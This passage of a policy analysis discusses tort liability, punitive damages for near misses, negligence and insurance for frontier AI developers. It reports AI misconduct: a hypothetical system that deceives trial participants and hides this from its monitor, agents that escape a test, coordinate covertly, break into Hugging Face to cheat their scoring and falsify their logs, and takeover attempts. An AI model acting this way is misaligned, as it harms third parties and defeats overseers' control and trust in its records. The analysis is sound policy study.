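The chance of a lawsuit is harder to judge, but it doesn't have to be very low to discourage care. If only half of accidents like the worm's escape led to a successful claim, moderate care would save the developer $2.5 million under strict liability. Since that care costs $3 million, the developer would skip it.

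Weil expects victims to be able to trace AI harms fairly well, at least compared with climate change, where nobody can link a particular flood to a particular power station. Kaminski, in *The Developing Law of AI*, takes the opposite view: AI harms tend to be systemic and large in scale, and plaintiffs will struggle to prove what caused them. *Certified Safe* adds that negligence is extremely difficult to prove when people understand the models so poorly. Weil and Kaminski may simply have different harms in mind. Taken together, the chance of a lawsuit and the ability to pay give roughly this picture:

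| Harm | Would the developer face a successful lawsuit? | Could it pay? | These two factors favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worm escapes from a company's test and does $100 million of damage | Probably, if victims can trace it | Yes | Liability |
| An AI system helps a thief steal someone's bank password | Often not, because the victim may never learn that AI was involved | Yes | Regulation |
| AI-generated disinformation affects an election | Probably not, because it causes no injury that courts compensate | Rarely matters | Regulation |
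| One company's published model puts pressure on a rival, which hurries and causes an accident | No, because the connection is too remote | Rarely matters | Regulation |
| An AI system causes a trillion-dollar catastrophe | Perhaps, if courts are still working | No | Regulation |

Weil concedes that liability would not cover the election and rivalry cases. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI became less careful under the pressure and caused an accident, no court would plausibly make Meta pay for it. Weil therefore accepts that some direct regulation of openly published models may be justified.

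### What would each system cost to run?

Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation. If companies take enough care to prevent every accident, the courts have nothing to do, but inspectors must still be paid. Shavell (2012) makes the same point in a later model of negligence, where a court examines a company's conduct only after harm and so can examine it more closely than a regulator does. But lawsuits are expensive when they happen. Shavell's survey cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

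For frontier AI the advantage is probably small. *Safety cases for frontier AI* notes that with so few developers, a regulator's enforcement costs are lower and its reviews are likely to be quicker and more thorough. The salaries of even a few hundred expert inspectors would be small compared with the $1 billion of expected harm in the example above. Weil's objection to regulation is mainly about the cost of complying with badly chosen rules, which could be much larger than the cost of inspectors.

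### Rules for companies that face both kinds of risk

In Shavell's model, each company has one possible accident, but a frontier developer could cause both a $100 million accident and a trillion-dollar one. The smaller accident resembles the top rows of Shavell's table, where the threat of lawsuits leads companies to take much of the care they should and the regulator can relax its minimum standard. The larger one resembles the bottom row, where that threat adds no further care and the regulator should set the standard as if lawsuits didn't exist. A legislature could therefore reasonably leave many everyday precautions to the courts, but it would be a mistake to weaken rules against catastrophe on the grounds that victims can sue.

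## Could lawsuits make developers pay for the catastrophes they risk?

Ordinary damages do little to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible or leave no working courts. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, thinks that when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a disaster, courts could make its developer pay for both the harm and the larger risk it had taken.

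According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal, Weil sees two main gaps in current American law: victims have to prove negligence, and they can rarely get punitive damages. The proposal would change both.

### How Weil's scheme works

Under strict liability, a victim would not have to show that the developer was careless. Weil explained on AXRP that carelessness would be hard to show because the victim has to point to a specific precaution that would have prevented the injury, and nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe. Product liability has much the same difficulty, because the victim would usually have to prove that the company could reasonably have designed the model more safely.

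Weil would therefore have courts treat training and deploying frontier models as abnormally dangerous. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, also argues for strict liability, on the grounds that even AI's creators admit they don't know what it can do.

Often one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it. Someone harmed by the model could sue every company whose part was abnormally dangerous. In most states, Weil says, the victim could collect the full amount from any one of them, and that company could then seek contributions from the others.

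The other change concerns punitive damages. Ordinary compensation deals with harms that a company or its insurer could pay for. A risk is uninsurable if the harm would be too large for either to pay for. Because a court can't collect damages for such a harm after it happens, Weil wants courts to award punitive damages earlier, after a "warning shot", which is a harm that reveals the same danger but is small enough to compensate.

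Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from the staff and from a less capable AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants suffer serious side effects and sue. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, which would have cost $1 trillion on average.

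| What the developer pays for | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The participants' injuries | 100 × $100,000 | $10 million |
| The risk of catastrophe | 0.2% × $1 trillion | $2 billion |
| Punitive damages for each participant | $2 billion ÷ 100 | $20 million |
| Total for each participant | $100,000 + $20 million | $20.1 million |

The developer had deployed a system that would deceive people, and was lucky that the system's goal was only to fill a clinical trial. A system with more ambitious goals might have behaved well until it could do much more damage. Weil argues that the developer probably couldn't have been confident in advance which kind of system it was deploying.

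The 0.2% is the risk the developer should have seen when it deployed the system. By the time of the trial, everyone knows no catastrophe occurred, but the way the system failed is new evidence of how dangerous it had been.

The scheme is meant to work mainly by making developers expect such awards. The developer in the earlier example had $50 billion in assets and could halve a 0.2% chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe for $0.4 billion. It refused because the precaution would save it only $0.05 billion in expected payments. Under Weil's scheme, the precaution would also cut the punitive damages after a warning shot from $2 billion to $1 billion, so the developer would take it if it thought a warning shot was at least 35% likely.

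Each participant in the clinical trial would receive 201 times what they had lost. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) discusses legislation that would put part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund instead.

### How large should the award be?

Weil would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the actual harm would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. Suppose the company could have protected the volunteers either by having a person telephone each of them or by training the system not to deceive. The calls would have left the larger danger untouched, so if they were much cheaper than the training, this would be a poor case for punitive damages. Awarding them in such cases might lead companies to prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

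Someone also has to decide which harms are uninsurable. Weil told AXRP that existing insurance policies cover up to about $10 billion, though the original paper used a threshold of $1 trillion. Courts could start with a low threshold and raise it for any developer that bought more cover. If a company showed it had a $100 billion policy, only risks of harm above that amount would count towards punitive damages.

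For the worst risks, the award may be too large to pay. On the podcast, Weil imagined a system that had a 0.01% chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001% chance of wiping out humanity. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million. At that value, the award would be $1 billion for the first risk and, with eight billion people alive, about $80 billion for the second. Most developers could not pay that, which is the same problem the scheme was meant to solve. Weil accepts that some awards would be too big to collect. The scheme would still strongly deter developers as long as near misses were much more likely than extinction, because a developer could lose everything after a near miss.

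### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar proposal earlier, in a blog post about "foom liability". Hanson would also add punitive damages when an AI system did harm in a way that suggested a greater danger, but would calculate them with a fixed formula. The court would check for a list of warning signs, such as whether the system was improving itself, and multiply the damages by the same factor for each sign present. If the factor were two, five signs would multiply the damages by 32.

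According to Weil, Hanson wanted the formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil told AXRP that they would keep most of that discretion because many of the signs are matters of degree. A court would still have to decide, for example, whether a system was improving itself enough to count. Weil also found the formula fairly arbitrary and doubted that every sign should have equal weight. A precaution that made a catastrophe much less likely would not lower the multiplier unless it also changed an answer on the checklist.

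Weil's formula is designed to track the risk itself, but its inputs are much harder to estimate. As a compromise, the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that experts work out a simple formula that came close to Weil's results. Weil liked the idea and said a legislature could write such a formula into law, but he didn't think anyone could produce a good one yet.

### What American law would have to change

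Courts could hold frontier AI developers strictly liable without new legislation by declaring their work abnormally dangerous, though Weil doesn't expect them to do so soon. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, excludes activities in common use. Ramakrishnan points out that frontier AI development will therefore find it harder to qualify as more companies build models with dangerous abilities. Courts have also generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to sellers of dangerous things, such as gun shops, as opposed to users.

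Punitive damages are the bigger obstacle because a plaintiff normally has to prove malice or recklessness to get them. Weil describes this as conduct that even "a normal unreasonable person" would have avoided. A developer that tested its model carefully and made an honest mistake would not owe them, however large the risk turned out to be.

The US Constitution also restricts how far punitive damages may exceed compensation, because a defendant is entitled to fair notice of the penalty. Weil says courts have been reluctant to approve high multiples, although some precedents support them. In the clinical-trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation.

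Weil argues for changing these rules mainly because compensation alone often deters too little. If only one victim in ten sues, a company pays for a tenth of the harm it does. Shavell and another economist, Polinsky, argued more than twenty years ago that punitive damages should make up the difference, whether or not the company acted with malice. Courts haven't adopted the idea. Weil suspects that many people see punitive damages as condemnation, and so find it wrong to impose them on a company that didn't behave badly.

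State legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, since statutes override judge-made law. A statute would also give companies advance notice, which might answer the constitutional objection. Weil would like lawyers to try the argument in court anyway, but the scheme realistically depends on legislation.

### Centrepiece or gap-filler?

Van der Merwe and colleagues think that tort law should fill the gap until proper regulation exists and support it afterwards. Weil wants it the other way round, with liability at the centre and other policies filling the gaps. They disagree about five problems in particular. (Two of their other disputes, over slow courts and overconfident developers, raise separate questions.)

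Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that victims could prove what caused their injuries, especially when other companies had modified the model or helped to deliver it. But Weil expects most harms to be traceable to a particular system. Strict liability would also leave victims with less to prove. In a negligence case, the victim must show that the developer did too little testing, that its model caused the injury, and that more testing would have prevented the injury, for example because the company would have found the fault and cancelled the release. Under strict liability, the victim would only have to link the injury to the model, though this wouldn't help victims who never find out that AI was involved.

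Weil agrees that existing law falls short on enormous harms and proposes punitive damages after near misses. This answers the point that a bankrupt company can't pay, at least for risks small enough that the company can afford the award. It doesn't fully answer the worry that judges limit liability they consider unfairly large, since they might well object to charging $2 billion for a $10 million injury.

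Van der Merwe and colleagues also question whether judges and juries know enough to decide such technical cases. Expert witnesses can help, but many of the leading experts have close ties to the companies. Ramakrishnan adds that the independent groups that test models rely on the developers for access, and that former employees of those developers founded many of these groups.

Under strict liability, a jury wouldn't have to decide what counts as reasonable care, but Weil's punitive damages would make setting the award much harder, because the jury would have to estimate the risk. Specialists disagree deeply about such estimates, and in the example, putting the risk at 0.02% rather than 0.2% would cut the award from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators need a similar estimate to decide how strict to be, and have to make it earlier. Juries' estimates also don't have to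 be precise, as long as they aren't biased in one direction. But a jury that has just heard from a hundred injured people could easily overestimate the danger, and errors in the same direction don't average out.

Strict liability could also reduce innovation. Weil says that, properly applied, it would discourage only activities whose risks exceed their expected benefits. But as the escaped-worm example showed, it can also stop a useful test if other people get most of the value. Weil proposes subsidising the kinds of AI development that benefit other people, through grants, tax credits or prizes.

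Weil also argues that regulation would inhibit innovation at least as much as liability would for the same gain in safety. Some rules would be too strict and others too lax, and companies facing liability would probably take the clearly worthwhile precautions even if no rule required them.

The fifth problem is that fear of creating evidence for plaintiffs can discourage companies from documenting risks. Weil doesn't address this in his reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, but they mention strict liability as a possible remedy. Under strict liability, companies are liable whether or not they were careless, so evidence of carelessness is less damaging. Van der Merwe and colleagues also suggest requiring companies to keep records of risks, or treating good records as evidence of care.

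Strict liability would remove only part of the problem, because companies would still have a reason to avoid finding out what harm their models had caused. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing between publishing a model's weights and running the model on servers that log its use. If the weights were published, victims of a cyberattack would find it harder to prove that the attacker had used the model, so publishing would help protect the developer from lawsuits even if it was riskier. A court might penalise the developer under negligence for making the riskier choice without a good reason, but strict liability would not add this penalty.

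The punitive damages Weil proposes could make companies even more secretive, because an internal memo that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% would be strong evidence for a $2 billion award. Weil would also hold a developer liable for risks it should have known about, which weakens ignorance as a defence, but a jury would still find it easier to rely on a number the company had written down.

### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

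In a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan takes a third position, arguing that negligence should be the basis of tort law for AI but that no kind of liability will be enough without regulation. In September 2024, Ramakrishnan had written in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities hadn't yet emerged. Ramakrishnan now writes that they are emerging.

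Part of the case for negligence is that it covers many situations. Product liability applies only when a company sells or distributes something, but developers can do harm without doing either. A thief might steal a badly protected model, or a model might escape while the company was using it internally. Ramakrishnan cites a recent case in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked into another company's database. This argument counts against relying on product liability, but not against Weil's strict liability, which could cover the same cases.

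The objection to strict liability is mainly that it would discourage developers from providing benefits. For example, if a developer has to pay whenever someone harms themselves using its model's answers about safe doses of a common medicine, it may make the model refuse such questions far too often. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the answer was unjustified. General subsidies of the kind Weil suggests wouldn't reduce the excessive refusals under strict liability, because the company would receive the same subsidy whether or not the model answered.

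Legislators could limit strict liability to unusually dangerous abilities, but Ramakrishnan thinks they would struggle to draw the line. An AI system that can attack a power grid by itself seems to qualify, but it's less clear whether one that finds flaws in complicated software, or in simple software, does too. The only sensible way to decide is to weigh how dangerous each ability is against the reasons for releasing it, which is what courts already do in negligence cases. Once many models have a dangerous ability, releasing another may help defenders more than attackers.

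Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's claim that developers can't be found negligent for deciding to build or release a model. In 2014 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could apply the same rule to an AI model. In the cases Ramakrishnan found, AI developers argued that they had taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

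Shavell pointed out that a negligence rule can produce more care than strict liability when a company can't pay damages in full. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose between three safety programmes. The table shows what each choice would cost, in millions of dollars, assuming that victims always sue and the court's standard is known in advance.

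| Safety programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost, negligence, if courts require the advanced programme | Developer's cost, negligence, if courts require the comprehensive one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
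| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 | 200 |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme, which costs it 60. A negligence rule works better if courts require the advanced programme, because the developer can then spend 50 on that programme and owe nothing. The comprehensive programme would be best for society, but if courts require it, the developer chooses the basic one and accepts the risk of bankruptcy. So negligence helps here only if courts require less than the ideal amount of care.

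This comparison is with ordinary strict liability, and Weil's punitive damages could do better than either rule. After a near miss, the developer would owe $1 billion if it had chosen the advanced programme and $200 million if it had chosen the comprehensive one. If near misses were fairly likely, the comprehensive programme would be well worth the extra $150 million.

Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove. If a chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide, for example, the jury could infer from this alone that the developer had been careless. A stronger version of the rule would require the developer to prove it had taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan would also let people sue over some of the financial and emotional injuries that negligence law now mostly excludes, such as losses from fraud by an AI sales agent.

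Courts are already more lenient about causation than Weil fears. In one American case, a ship's captain chose not to go back for a crewman who had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the man, but the court awarded full damages. Judges could be similarly generous to a victim who shows that an AI developer was clearly careless.

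These changes would answer many of Weil's complaints about negligence without exposing careful developers to strict liability, but they would not make companies look for risks they would rather not know about. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate and disclose harms, and personal liability for executives who hadn't hired independent investigators before a catastrophe. The article concludes that even these measures probably wouldn't be enough without regulation.

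### Harms that lawsuits can't reach

Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that even if the law changed in every way he wants, courts couldn't deal with election interference or with long causal chains, such as when a company has an accident because a rival's progress made it hurry.

Liability also doesn't solve the public-good problem with safety research. A developer that faces lawsuits has a reason to make its own models safer, but it gains nothing from preventing accidents at other companies. Weil would support this research with public subsidies and philanthropy as well as prizes.

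Liability is also harder to enforce against foreign developers, and companies might move their work abroad if one country imposed strong liability. Victims could still sue them, but a judgment is worth little against a company with few assets in the victims' country. Countries could agree by treaty to enforce each other's judgments, though Weil doubts that the United States and China would manage this. Liability also can't make a company fend off a foreign government's hackers if it isn't able to. Weil would accept security rules and direct government help for that purpose.

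Governments are the hardest to influence through liability. Many are immune from lawsuits by default, and Weil expects that to continue for AI. A government that allowed lawsuits would still pay damages with public money, and its officials care more about political consequences than about damages. If a government took over the leading AI companies, liability and most ordinary regulation would lose most of their force. Governments will also use AI systems built by private companies, and Weil thinks that restraining governments will probably require other approaches, such as designing AI systems to obey the law.

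## Would warnings and court judgments come in time?

Weil's scheme charges a developer for the risk of catastrophe only after a smaller accident has happened, someone has noticed it, and a court has ruled against the developer. If such accidents are rare, or if courts take too long, the scheme may do little.

### How common near misses would have to be

Let *R* be the expected catastrophic loss from deploying a model: the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the harm. Let *f* be the probability that the deployment leads to a near miss the developer has to pay for. If the court awards *D* in punitive damages, the developer expects to pay *f* × *D*. For this to equal the risk it created, the award has to be

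*D* = *R* / *f*

The rarer near misses are, the larger each award has to be. But a developer can't pay more than its assets, *A*, so *R* / *f* must not exceed *A*. In other words,

*f* ≥ *R* / *A*

In the earlier example, a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe makes *R* $2 billion, and the developer has $50 billion, so *f* has to be at least 4%. These figures are made up and leave out ordinary compensation. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

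| Chance of a near miss that leads to payment | Award needed | Most the developer can pay | Expected payment | Expected payment if the award is always 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 50 | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 20 | 50 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 4% | 50 | 50 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 200 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The last column uses the award from Weil's clinical-trial example, which was the whole of *R*. That amount is right only if a near miss was certain. Weil told AXRP that courts should allocate liability for the unrealised risk "across the practically compensable cases", which fits with dividing by *f*. Weil's formula also includes how far the precautions against the actual harm would have reduced the risk of catastrophe, which this condition leaves out.

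A jury that divided by *f* would have to estimate it just after seeing a near miss, and might well overestimate how common near misses are. If *f* was really 10% and the jury put it at 50%, it would award $4 billion instead of the correct $20 billion.

The 4% counts only near misses that end in payment. If people notice half of all near misses, and half of those lead to a successful claim, near misses have to happen in 16% of deployments. The minimum also rises as the catastrophe becomes more likely. At a 2% chance, *R* is $20 billion, so *f* has to be at least 40%. Above a 5% chance, *R* is more than the developer owns, so the developer would not pay for the whole risk even if a near miss were certain to happen.

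If *f* is below the minimum, the developer may also lose its reason to make a catastrophe less likely. Suppose *f* is 1%. Halving the risk of catastrophe would lower the award needed from $200 billion to $100 billion, but the developer has only $50 billion and would lose all of it either way. It can reduce its expected payment only by having fewer near misses.

### Which dangers give a warning?

Filan worried that very capable AI systems might not cause small accidents, because such a system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it.

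Weil described two ways a dangerous system might still give itself away. It might have a narrow goal and not mind being caught, like the system that only wanted to finish its clinical trial. Or it might try to take over and fail. It might, for example, scam people online to build up resources, and even seize control of its own server, before someone shut it down. A system with larger ambitions might not wait until it was sure to succeed, because further training could change its goals.

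Even if one system gave no warnings, a slightly different version of it might. Weil thinks developers would therefore still have some reason to be careful, since they can't be sure which version they have built. But Weil admits not knowing how likely the harms are, or whether some kinds of failure have no milder form. In *The limits of liability*, Weil concludes that the scheme would not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots.

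### Removing the warnings but not the danger

Companies might also prevent the small accidents but leave the large risk in place. Weil told AXRP that this was "a failure mode I'm worried about".

A developer's incentive to reduce near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe depends on how courts set the award. Suppose *f* is 10% and courts always award $2 billion. A developer that halves the number of near misses saves $100 million in expected payments, even if a catastrophe remains just as likely. If courts instead divide the $2 billion by *f*, the award doubles from $20 billion to $40 billion and the developer saves nothing. Dividing by *f* removes the incentive only if the court can tell that near misses have become rarer and the developer can afford the award.

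Weil addresses this problem by making the award depend on how closely the small harm and the large risk are linked. This removes the reward for the wrong kind of fix, but the developer then doesn't pay for dangers that are only weakly linked to small accidents. If preventing near misses would remove only a tenth of the $2 billion risk, the developer would pay for $200 million of it and would not have to pay for the rest.

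The court would also have to find out why the system misbehaved, which takes more than a record of what it did. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wants companies to log such misbehaviour and investigate the most serious cases in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the investigators would ask what "motives" led to the behaviour and how training had produced them. A jury using Weil's formula would need much the same information.

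### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. Hundreds of the agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models.

OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports METR's findings. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, so they looked for ways to cheat the automated scoring. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway.

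The incident is quite close to Weil's clinical-trial example, because the agents used forbidden means to reach a narrow goal without OpenAI's staff noticing. It is much less clear how close the incident came to catastrophe. A plaintiff would say OpenAI was lucky that the agents were pursuing only a test score, while OpenAI might answer that agents taking a test were never likely to pursue much else.

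Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. So the public knows about this near miss partly because the victim was a technology company that could spot the attack, which a small business might not have been able to do.

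Future near misses could be harder to reconstruct. The agents worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful fakes in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though all the fakes they saw were small. The investigators also had so much material to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Near misses of some kind don't seem rare. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. This is mildly encouraging for Weil's scheme, but we can't get a value for *f* without knowing how many tests the companies ran and how many of the incidents injured someone who could sue. California also says OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from its experimental models,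 so the 80 incidents are better evidence of the danger of testing than of the danger of released products.

The incident also shows why a court would find it hard to judge the link between small and large harms. OpenAI could probably have prevented the break-in by isolating its agents better. That would also help contain more dangerous agents in later tests, but it would not make any agent less willing to cheat, and it would do little once a company had released a model to the public. The court would have to decide how much of the larger danger better isolation would have removed.

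### What California and the federal government are doing about it

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

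California relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on the law of public nuisance, which covers activities that endanger the public. It wants the court to forbid further violations, impose civil penalties and order OpenAI to remove the danger.

The suit resembles Weil's scheme in that it is partly about harm that hasn't happened. The state argues that almost anything connected to the internet could be at risk next time, and quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". But a penalty for breaking the Unfair Competition Law is not a charge for expected catastrophic loss. To set that charge under Weil's scheme, the court would have to estimate how likely the test was to end in catastrophe. Even a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe would add $100 million to the award, or $1 billion if only a tenth of such tests led to a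 near miss that the developer had to pay for.

The orders California wants are closer to direct regulation, because a judge would be telling OpenAI how it may test its models. But a regulator could have done so before the break-in.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, is further from charging anyone for catastrophic risk. On 14 October it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of that law. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to the news site Axios, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The inquiry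 could still produce evidence that helps other people sue.

A group of state attorneys general came closest to objecting to the risk itself. According to the Iowa Attorney General, they said in an August letter that OpenAI's inability or unwillingness to make its products safe posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm" to their states. But the letter cost OpenAI nothing directly.

These cases also show why companies might keep near misses to themselves. OpenAI gave METR's investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. California says its subpoenas produced little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is right, OpenAI was more open with researchers who could not penalise it than with a government that could. The state is also using OpenAI's admission about the 80 incidents against the company. The researchers, Wijk and colleagues, write that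 the possibility of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again affected some of their decisions while drafting their report.

### How long would a judgment take?

California sued four months after the break-in, and the case has barely begun. Contested injury lawsuits often take years to reach a verdict, and a company facing an enormous award has a strong incentive to appeal. In 1994, a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages for the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The appeals lasted until 2008, when the US Supreme Court cut the award to about $500 million. That case was unusually slow, but appeals could also be slow for an award as large as Weil has in mind.

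AI is developing much faster than courts can rule on it. In its November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, a three-year lawsuit would span about six years of progress at the earlier pace. The estimate covers only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But even at the earlier pace, a court ruling in 2029 on agents from 2026 would concern technology that companies had long since replaced. Lifland's group expects AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027, well before such a ruling.

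Delay alone weakens deterrence less than one might expect. If a developer discounts future costs at 10% a year, losing $50 billion in four years is like losing about $34 billion today, which raises the minimum value of *f* from 4% to about 6%. Delay matters more if the developer doubts that anyone will collect the money. If it thinks there is only an even chance that the courts and the company will still be working normally by then, the minimum doubles to about 12%.

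Weil replies that the scheme works through what companies expect to pay, so it could succeed without anyone ever paying an award. Filan thought ten cases would still be much better than one, because some victims never sue and juries vary. Several awards would make the next one easier to predict.

This is a good answer if a legislature has already passed the rule, since companies could start planning for it at once. It is much weaker if the rule has to come from the courts. A company could not be sure it would have to pay for unrealised risks until a case had survived its appeals, and Weil doesn't expect courts to adopt the rule anyway. So most of the delay that matters comes before the law changes, when developers still pay nothing extra in court for catastrophic risk.

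Judges can also issue temporary orders while a case continues, so a lawsuit like California's could restrict risky tests long before it led to any payment.

In August, before any court had ruled, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Fear of lawsuits may have been one reason. But OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and it had just learned from another company that its agents were out of control, which might have been reason enough to slow down.

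## Could insurance or taxes charge companies before harm occurs?

A company with liability insurance pays for its risks every year, whether or not anyone sues it. A tax on risk would do the same, so neither depends on a near miss or a court ruling. But insurers or governments would have to price the danger before anything has gone wrong, and nobody has data on AI catastrophes.

### How a premium turns a future loss into a present cost

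An insurer charges roughly what it expects to pay out, plus its expenses and profit. Suppose the earlier developer, with $50 billion in assets, has a 0.2% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm and could halve that chance with a precaution costing $0.4 billion a year. If the law made the developer insure the whole trillion, the premium would be at least $2 billion a year, or $1 billion with the precaution. The developer would take the precaution because it would save $1 billion a year in premiums, whereas under liability alone it would save only $0.05 billion.

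No insurer could sell such a policy. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. In this example, the premium for that much cover would be about $40 million, and the precaution would reduce it by $20 million. The developer would also save $50 million in expected payments from its own assets. The total saving of $70 million is far too little to justify a precaution costing $400 million.

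Trout therefore doesn't rely on insurance to make the largest developers pay for more of the harm. The main benefit would be a second judge of the risk, one that loses money if it underestimates the danger. An insurer can inspect a company, charge it more for being careless, insist on particular precautions or refuse to cover it. If insurance is compulsory, a refusal stops the project. (Trout works for an AI insurance firm and so has an interest in the answer, though the firm did not fund the research.)

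Nuclear power gives some evidence that a second assessment of risk can help. A 1981 study inferred from insurance premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. Researchers who reviewed the accident record in 1992 found that the insurers' figure was more accurate.

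But insurers can also miss a danger completely. Before the 11 September 2001 attacks, they usually included terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers price a danger fairly well if they know it exists, even when they can't measure it precisely, but badly if they haven't thought of it. AI companies have already identified some possible catastrophes, such as AI helping someone make biological weapons, so insurers at least know to look for those.

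### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance can also make a company less careful because the insurer pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance improves safety overall only if the insurer's checks on the company outweigh this effect.

Trout expects the largest gains from insurance for rare, severe accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers. Customers already punish a company for smaller failures by leaving. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance seems to have reduced large oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but for small, frequent pollution it did little good and sometimes made things worse.

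How well insurance works also depends on what the company is liable for. An insurer can cut its costs by preventing accidents or by helping its customer avoid blame for them. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hide damaging information. Clear and strict liability gives insurers less reason to do this, because evidence of carelessness then matters less.

Insurers also put more effort into a few large customers than into many small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get much more attention. A specialised insurer with no competitors has a further reason to pay for safety research, since no rival can use the results to win away its customers. The best-known successes mostly involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders.

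Trout uses these conditions to compare two laws that would make AI companies buy insurance:

| | Worse law | Better law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and the businesses that use their models | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophes |
| Cover required | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Can the insurer exclude the worst harms? | Yes | No |
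| Can a company use a subsidiary that insures only its parent? | Yes | No |
| Expected result | Insurers compete on price and wait for claims data, while the largest companies insure themselves | One specialised insurer studies the danger in advance |

The better law would be hard to put into practice because nobody currently sells the policy. After talking with insurers, Trout thinks a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of that amount. The market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million. Trout proposes that the government encourage AI companies to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint pool if the companies don't. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which the leading developers could afford.

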